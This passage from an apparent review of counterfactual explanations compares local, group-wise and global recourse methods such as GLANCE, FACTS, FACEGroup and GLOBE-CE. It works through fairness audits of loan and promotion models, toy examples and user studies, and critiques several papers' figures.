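| Density | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 1,022 |
| Validity and density | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 327 |
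| Validity, density and number of groups | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 17 |
| All five terms | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 17 |

The low plausibility is more likely caused by the search, which has to adjust the vectors, magnitudes and group memberships together, than by the pressure to form groups. Removing that pressure raised plausibility only from 0.07 to 0.09, although the number of groups grew from 17 to 327. Even with density as the only term besides distance, plausibility reached just 0.29, while the local setting reached 1.00 with every counterfactual valid.

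Furman and colleagues also conclude from this ablation that the grouping terms increase distance, but their figures show a slight decrease, from 0.50 to 0.47 or 0.48, well within the variation between folds.

On the Wine dataset, the group-wise search ended with one group in every fold, so its answer had the same form as a global one, but its plausibility was 0.72, compared with 0.95 for the global search. With about 12 wines per fold, that is a difference of roughly three wines, so chance may have played a part. The group-wise search may also have settled on a worse shared vector because it began with many vectors and merged them, while the global search began with one.

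Within the group-wise setting, using more groups improves the results. In one ablation, plausibility rose from 0.51 with two groups to 0.65 with ten. In the earlier version, weakening the penalty on the number of groups raised the average number from 2.5 to 26.5 and plausibility from 0.85 to 0.97, with slightly smaller distances. Both comparisons stay within the same kind of search, and their results agree with the theory. The drop appears only between the global and group-wise searches.

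Different density models or thresholds in those two sets of runs could also have contributed. On Blobs, Law and Wine, average log-density was higher in the group-wise setting even though fewer counterfactuals reached the threshold. A few counterfactuals in very dense regions could produce the same pattern, so the averages don't show whether the models or thresholds differed.

An easy test would be to start the group-wise search from the global solution and keep that solution unless the search finds a better one. If plausibility on HELOC then rose to at least 0.46, that would show the original starting point was the problem.

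### Credit applicants and handwritten digits

Furman and colleagues illustrate group-wise explanations with HELOC applicants and allow changes to five features. These are the number of accounts in good standing, the shares of revolving and instalment debt still owed, and the numbers of revolving and instalment accounts with a balance. The search produced six groups.

In the largest group, the main advice is to use less of the available revolving credit, with small changes elsewhere. Another group mainly needs more accounts in good standing. The smallest group needs the most extensive changes, with large reductions in both kinds of debt and many more accounts in good standing.

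All six groups need more accounts in good standing and less revolving debt, and they differ mainly in the proportions of these two changes. An auditor could learn from this that the model treats heavy use of revolving credit as a problem for nearly everyone it refuses.

All six groups also receive advice to increase the number of instalment accounts with a balance, which, as the researchers note, means taking on new loans. This is questionable advice for the group they describe as "severely overleveraged borrowers". It is still useful to an auditor, because it suggests that the model rates borrowers more favourably for having more instalment loans, even when they are deep in debt.

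Furman and colleagues infer these descriptions of borrowers from the changes each group needs. For instance, when a group needs more accounts in good standing, they suggest that its members have short credit histories. Checking the members' current records would show whether this is true.

The second case concerns what would turn an image of a 9 into a 0, a 6 into a 3 and a 7 into a 1. Each shift vector is an image that shows which pixels to darken or lighten. The method formed two groups without the density term and three with it. Furman and colleagues judge the digits produced with the term to be more realistic and easier to interpret.

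The pictures make a shared change easy to understand, but they are a few chosen examples. Over the whole Digits test, only 36% of the group-wise counterfactuals were plausible. Shared vectors are also hard to apply to images because a vector changes the same pixels in every image. If two people write a 7 in different places or at different angles, the stroke to remove lies in different pixels.

### Shared changes in graphs and images

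One way around this problem is to apply the same change to a model's internal representation of each image instead of to its pixels. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) uses a diffusion autoencoder, which compresses an image into a list of numbers and can rebuild an image from them. A single direction in the space of all such lists, called the latent space, can correspond to a visible feature, such as a smile, which affects different pixels in different photographs.

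Sobieski and Biecek found directions that can reverse a classifier's decision across an entire dataset of images. They found these directions from a single image, using the classifier's outputs but not its internals. The directions are the image counterpart of GLOBE-CE's shared direction, except that GLOBE-CE tests its candidates on the whole affected population. Sobieski and Biecek also use a second type of direction to make the explanations more varied.

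The result suggests that one shared direction can work far beyond small tabular datasets if the representation is good. The explanation then depends on both the autoencoder and the classifier. The direction also has no label, so someone has to look at the changed images and decide what they have in common.

*Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* explains many rejected graphs with a small shared set of accepted graphs, rather than with shared changes. This set covered 46.9% more of the rejected graphs than the best local explainer did, and the changes needed to reach it were 9.5% smaller. As with AReS, a shared explanation can do better than local ones only if the local explainers searched imperfectly or the comparison limited how many of their counterfactuals counted.

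*Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026) introduces GCSGNN, a classifier trained to make predictions and generate global counterfactuals at the same time. Like the image method, it works in a latent space, which avoids searching the enormous number of ways to add or remove parts of a graph. In experiments on real datasets, its global counterfactuals were valid and worked for other graphs.

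Training the two together should make the explanations more faithful to the network. But an auditor examining a model already in use can't retrain it, so they would still need a method that works from the outside.

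## What each scale is good for in practice

### The refused applicant

Only a local explanation reliably shows a refused applicant what would lead to approval. In the United States, applicants also have a legal right to demand the reasons for a loan denial under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) points out. With advice written for everyone, an applicant like B may have to move 5 points further than necessary, or may still be refused. Group-wise advice fits better, but it describes a typical member, so an applicant may still have to find out how far to move.

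Local explanations can look arbitrary when applicants compare them, even if each one is valid. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people with similar finances, one of whom is told to earn more and the other to find a co-signer and improve a credit score. A lender could reduce this problem by offering each applicant several options, since similar people would then probably see some of the same ones.

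### The auditor

An auditor who suspects unequal treatment usually knows which groups to compare, such as men and women. The standard measure is *burden*, the average local cost of recourse in each group, which requires no shared explanation. Using the costs of a shared explanation instead can mislead the auditor, especially when one group is small.

Suppose the toy lender that requires 10 on either score has refused 100 people. Ninety belong to a majority group and have C's scores (7, 2), and the other ten belong to a minority group and have B's scores (2, 7). Everyone is 3 points from approval, so the burden is equal for both groups.

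| Explanation | Each majority applicant | Each minority applicant | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate local answers | Approved after +3 | Approved after +3 | 100% approved, average cost 3 |
| One action, +3 income | Approved after +3 | Refused | 90% approved, average cost 3 |
| One direction, income | Approved after +3 | Approved after +8 | 100% approved, average cost 3.5 |
| One action, +3 on both scores | Approved after +6 | Approved after +6 | 100% approved, average cost 6 |

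The income action and the income direction both look good overall because the minority is small. The action helps no minority applicant, but it works for 90% of applicants overall, which would pass the 80% threshold that Kavouras and colleagues used for GLANCE. The direction has the lowest total cost of any single direction that gets everyone approved, but the minority bears all of the extra cost.

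A second action or direction would solve the problem, but a penalty on the number of groups can prevent this. With Furman and colleagues' published weights and 100 starting vectors, keeping the ten minority applicants in a separate group adds about 700 to the objective. Moving them into the majority's group adds only 50, the extra points they need in the income direction. Ignoring density, the best solution under this objective therefore merges the groups.

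A search can also form groups that mix the people an auditor must compare. Suppose it finds an income group and a savings group, each half men and half women, and in both groups the men need 2 points and the women 4. Both groups need 3 points on average, so comparing them doesn't show the difference between men and women. In the 2024 version of GLANCE, Kavouras and colleagues let users of the tree algorithm choose the features that define the groups, so an auditor could split the population by sex first.

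### Audits by subgroup

FACTS, the method in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, takes a readable description, such as "from the US with at least nine years of education", and splits the refused people who fit it by a protected attribute. It then tests the same list of actions on each group. FACTS ranks the descriptions by the size of the gap between the groups' results, which helps an auditor find bias that affects only part of the population.

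Kavouras and colleagues show why average cost isn't enough with an example of ten employees, five of each race, all rated by a model as poor candidates for promotion. The average cost of changing that rating, called the burden, is 2 for race 0 and 2.2 for race 1, so race 1 seems worse off. But one person with a cost of 6 accounts for the difference, and the other four members of race 1 need at most 2. If any change that costs more than 2 is unrealistic, 80% of race 1 can reach promotion but only 60% of race 0 can, so race 0 seems worse off.

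FACTS measures the availability of recourse in two ways:

- *Micro-effectiveness* is the share of a group for whom at least one action on the list works. People choose separately, as with local explanations.
- *Macro-effectiveness* is the largest share for whom the same action works, as with a shared action.

Individual costs and shared actions can lead to different conclusions. In one part of the promotion example, both races face the same individual costs, but one race mostly needs more valuable contracts and the other mostly needs greater efficiency. A shared action representing a training programme would help two thirds of one race and nobody in the other. Because the employer would pay for the programme, who benefits matters more than the employees' individual costs. An auditor of a policy therefore needs to test shared actions separately on each protected group.

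Both measures work without a cost function, which is useful because the choice of costs can determine whether a test finds unfairness. Another test in FACTS, *equal choice for recourse*, also needs no cost function. It counts the actions that work for at least a given share of each group and requires the counts to match. The result depends on how the possible actions are divided into separate entries. If "+3 income" and "+4 income" are listed separately, a group can gain choices without gaining a new route to approval.

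FACEGroup, by Fragkathoulas and colleagues, restricts recourse to routes through real data. Each recorded person is a point in a network, and a link joins two points if the change between them is small and feasible. A counterfactual counts only if a chain of links leads to it. If sex can't change, each connected part of the network contains only men or only women.

For each protected group, FACEGroup selects a few approved profiles and measures coverage, the share of the group that can reach one of them within a cost limit. Suppose all the men can do so at a cost of 2, while half of the women need 2 and the other half 4. At a limit of 4, coverage is 100% for both groups, which hides the women's higher costs. Fragkathoulas and colleagues therefore add up coverage over a range of limits. Between 0 and 4, the area under the coverage curve is 2 for men and 1 for women.

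They also compare how many profiles each group needs for full coverage. This number can't be lower than the number of separate parts in the group's network. A minority with few records could therefore look worse off because its points are too far apart to link, even if the model treats everyone alike. An isolated cluster of women in the network may also have no matching cluster of men, whereas FACTS compares men and women who fit the same description.

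### Individual and group fairness together

Ezzeddine and colleagues use the measures from FACTS to generate explanations rather than to audit a model. They train a program by trial and error to propose up to five actions. One reward rises with the share of people who obtain recourse and falls when that share differs between two protected groups or when the changes are large. A second reward favors an equal number of actions that work for each group. The "hybrid" setting adds the two rewards.

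The table shows the percentage of each protected group that obtained recourse. SSL is a criminal justice dataset.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Equal effectiveness, free choice of action | Equal choice | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, gender | 87 and 83 | 61.6 and 61.1 | 85 and 86 |
| Adult, race | 100 and 100 | 97.5 and 98.5 | 99 and 100 |
| SSL, gender | 98 and 94 | 98 and 92 | 98 and 92 |

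The hybrid setting combined both goals with little reduction in success rates, although on SSL its gap was 6 points, compared with 4 without the second reward. Its large advantage over equal choice on the Alzheimer's data is partly due to the stopping rule. Under equal choice, the search may stop once both groups have the same number of actions that work for at least 60% of people.

The method's individual fairness component is weaker than its name suggests. Ezzeddine and colleagues define individual fairness as giving similar people similar counterfactuals, but no term in the reward compares two similar people. Their "individual effectiveness" is micro-effectiveness, which they compare between protected groups. A limit of five actions makes similar people more likely to get similar counterfactuals, but doesn't guarantee it.

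An auditor shouldn't use this method to examine a model, because it is designed to reduce the differences the auditor wants to measure. Ezzeddine and colleagues recognise that the method could make an unfair model look fair, and trained their models to meet fairness criteria before generating explanations.

### The developer

A developer wants to find out what a model has learned, including mistakes nobody thought to look for. Thousands of local explanations are too many to read. A single global direction can leave out much of what the model has learned, as the income direction leaves out savings in the toy lender example.

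A few groups formed by the search would show both routes. Such groups are a poor basis for an audit, but they suit a developer, who doesn't yet know which groups matter. In the HELOC case, they drew attention to the odd advice to take on more instalment loans. The developer then needs local explanations to reproduce the problem on particular inputs.

In the 2024 version of GLANCE, Kavouras and colleagues distinguish two ways to present a short list of actions. They recommend *implicit* explanations, in which each person takes the easiest action that works, for understanding a model as a whole. An *explicit* explanation assigns one action to each described group, which suits a targeted policy.

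### What user studies have measured

*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) cites a review that found direct user tests for only about 7% of counterfactual methods. The paper grew out of focus groups with dairy farmers who were trying out a model that predicts udder infections. The farmers often saw warnings for several similar cows at once. Separate explanations might give a target blood-cell count of 19 for one cow and 74 for another, while a shared target of 54 would make the pattern easier to see.

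In a user study, 207 participants guessed whether a model would predict an income above $50,000 for each of 40 people in the Adult census data. After each guess, they saw the model's answer and a counterfactual. One condition used a separate counterfactual for each person, and another gave the same target values to each set of five similar people. A third added a hint that the person belonged to a group. Participants then made the same guesses about 40 new people without explanations.

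| Average result | Separate (68 participants) | Group (70) | Group with hint (69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on new cases | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| Satisfaction score | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust score | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

The conditions did not differ significantly on any measure in the overall tests. (The published test for satisfaction repeats the figures for confidence, but the averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.06, above the usual threshold.) Accuracy across all conditions rose from 79.5% in the first phase to 82.9% in the second. Every condition included explanations, so practice alone might account for the rise.

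Warren and colleagues nevertheless report "modest but definite improvements", because another test found a significant upward trend from separate counterfactuals to groups to groups with hints. For accuracy, this test ranks the three conditions on each of the 40 questions, so it treats the questions rather than the participants as the sample. Slightly abler participants in one condition could therefore produce the same trend. The study is better read as promising but tentative evidence, especially since participants were already right about 80% of the time and had little room to improve.

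Participants also tended to do better on sets of similar cases when the cases appeared close together. The correlation between the gaps in a set and accuracy was strongest with the hint (−0.69), but each correlation is based on only eight sets. The pattern also appeared with separate counterfactuals (−0.43), so showing similar cases together may help on its own.

*Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually* (Warren, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper by the same four researchers, also presents user tests of group counterfactuals. Kavouras and colleagues say they based their GLANCE study partly on that paper. Their study asked 55 people, mostly PhD students and machine learning researchers, which explanations they preferred.

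In the first part, participants ranked three outputs, and the researchers converted the ranks into points. GLANCE with three actions scored 473 points, the full output of GLOBE-CE scored 277, and GLOBE-CE cut to three actions scored 241. The full GLOBE-CE output contained 58 to 526 actions and scored lower than GLANCE, even though it was more effective and had a lower cost.

In the second part, participants chose between pairs of unnamed methods. Even when a competitor Pareto dominated GLANCE, 74.5% chose GLANCE, citing its steadier results. Some found cost hard to interpret without knowing the subject.

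These results measure specialists' preferences. They don't show whether a short list helps anyone understand a model, or whether a refused applicant would want one. Two other studies asked people to find bias in a model, but both were small. Ley and colleagues had eight participants for each method. Rawal and Lakkaraju had 21 in total, and Warren and colleagues question whether that was enough to detect a difference.

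None of these studies compared all three scales. A useful experiment would give local, group-wise and global explanations of the same model to people with different tasks, such as getting an application approved, comparing two groups or finding a planted error.

### One framework for different users

A single framework helps most when one person needs to move between scales. The distance and plausibility measures stay the same, and the user can change the number of groups. When Furman and colleagues varied that number from two to ten, most of the gain in plausibility came by seven groups, so a developer could reasonably stop there. Trying several settings is also practical with a graphics processor, which cut a group-wise run with the neural network from 238 seconds to 31.

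Using one framework for all three scales requires five weights, a density threshold and a validity margin. Furman and colleagues used the same weights for every dataset, which spares users from tuning them. But a fixed weight still reflects a judgement, such as how much extra change a minority should make so that the explanation has one fewer group. Kavouras and colleagues argue against adding up objectives that have no common unit. GLANCE's limit of "at most four actions" is also easier to explain to an auditor than a weight of 10,000. The groups in the matrix formula lack the readable descriptions that rules provide.

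Furman and colleagues compare the scales in a table of ratings, some of which appear below.

| Aspect | Local | Group-wise | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness analysis | Limited | Strong | Weak |
| Actionability | High for each instance | High for each group | Low |
| Privacy concerns | Higher risk | Minimal | Minimal |
| Scalability | Low | Moderate to high | High |

These ratings are judgements based on earlier literature rather than measurements. The "strong" rating for fairness analysis holds only if the groups match the auditor's question. The low scalability rating for local explanations conflicts with the paper's own running times, in which the local setting was the fastest. Group-wise explanations can also expose individuals, because a group may have only one member and the shared profiles in FACEGroup are real records from the data.

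The definition of an acceptable change is the hardest part of the framework to share among users. An applicant needs advice that doesn't involve changing race, while an auditor may want to vary race, as in the law school experiment. An applicant also needs a plausible target, but a developer can learn from an implausible one, such as a digit that the classifier mislabels.

Even a list of changeable features can be questionable. For SSL, Ezzeddine and colleagues count a person's age at their latest arrest as changeable, although nobody can choose to change it. A framework can let each user set different costs and constraints, but the resulting distances can't then be compared between users.
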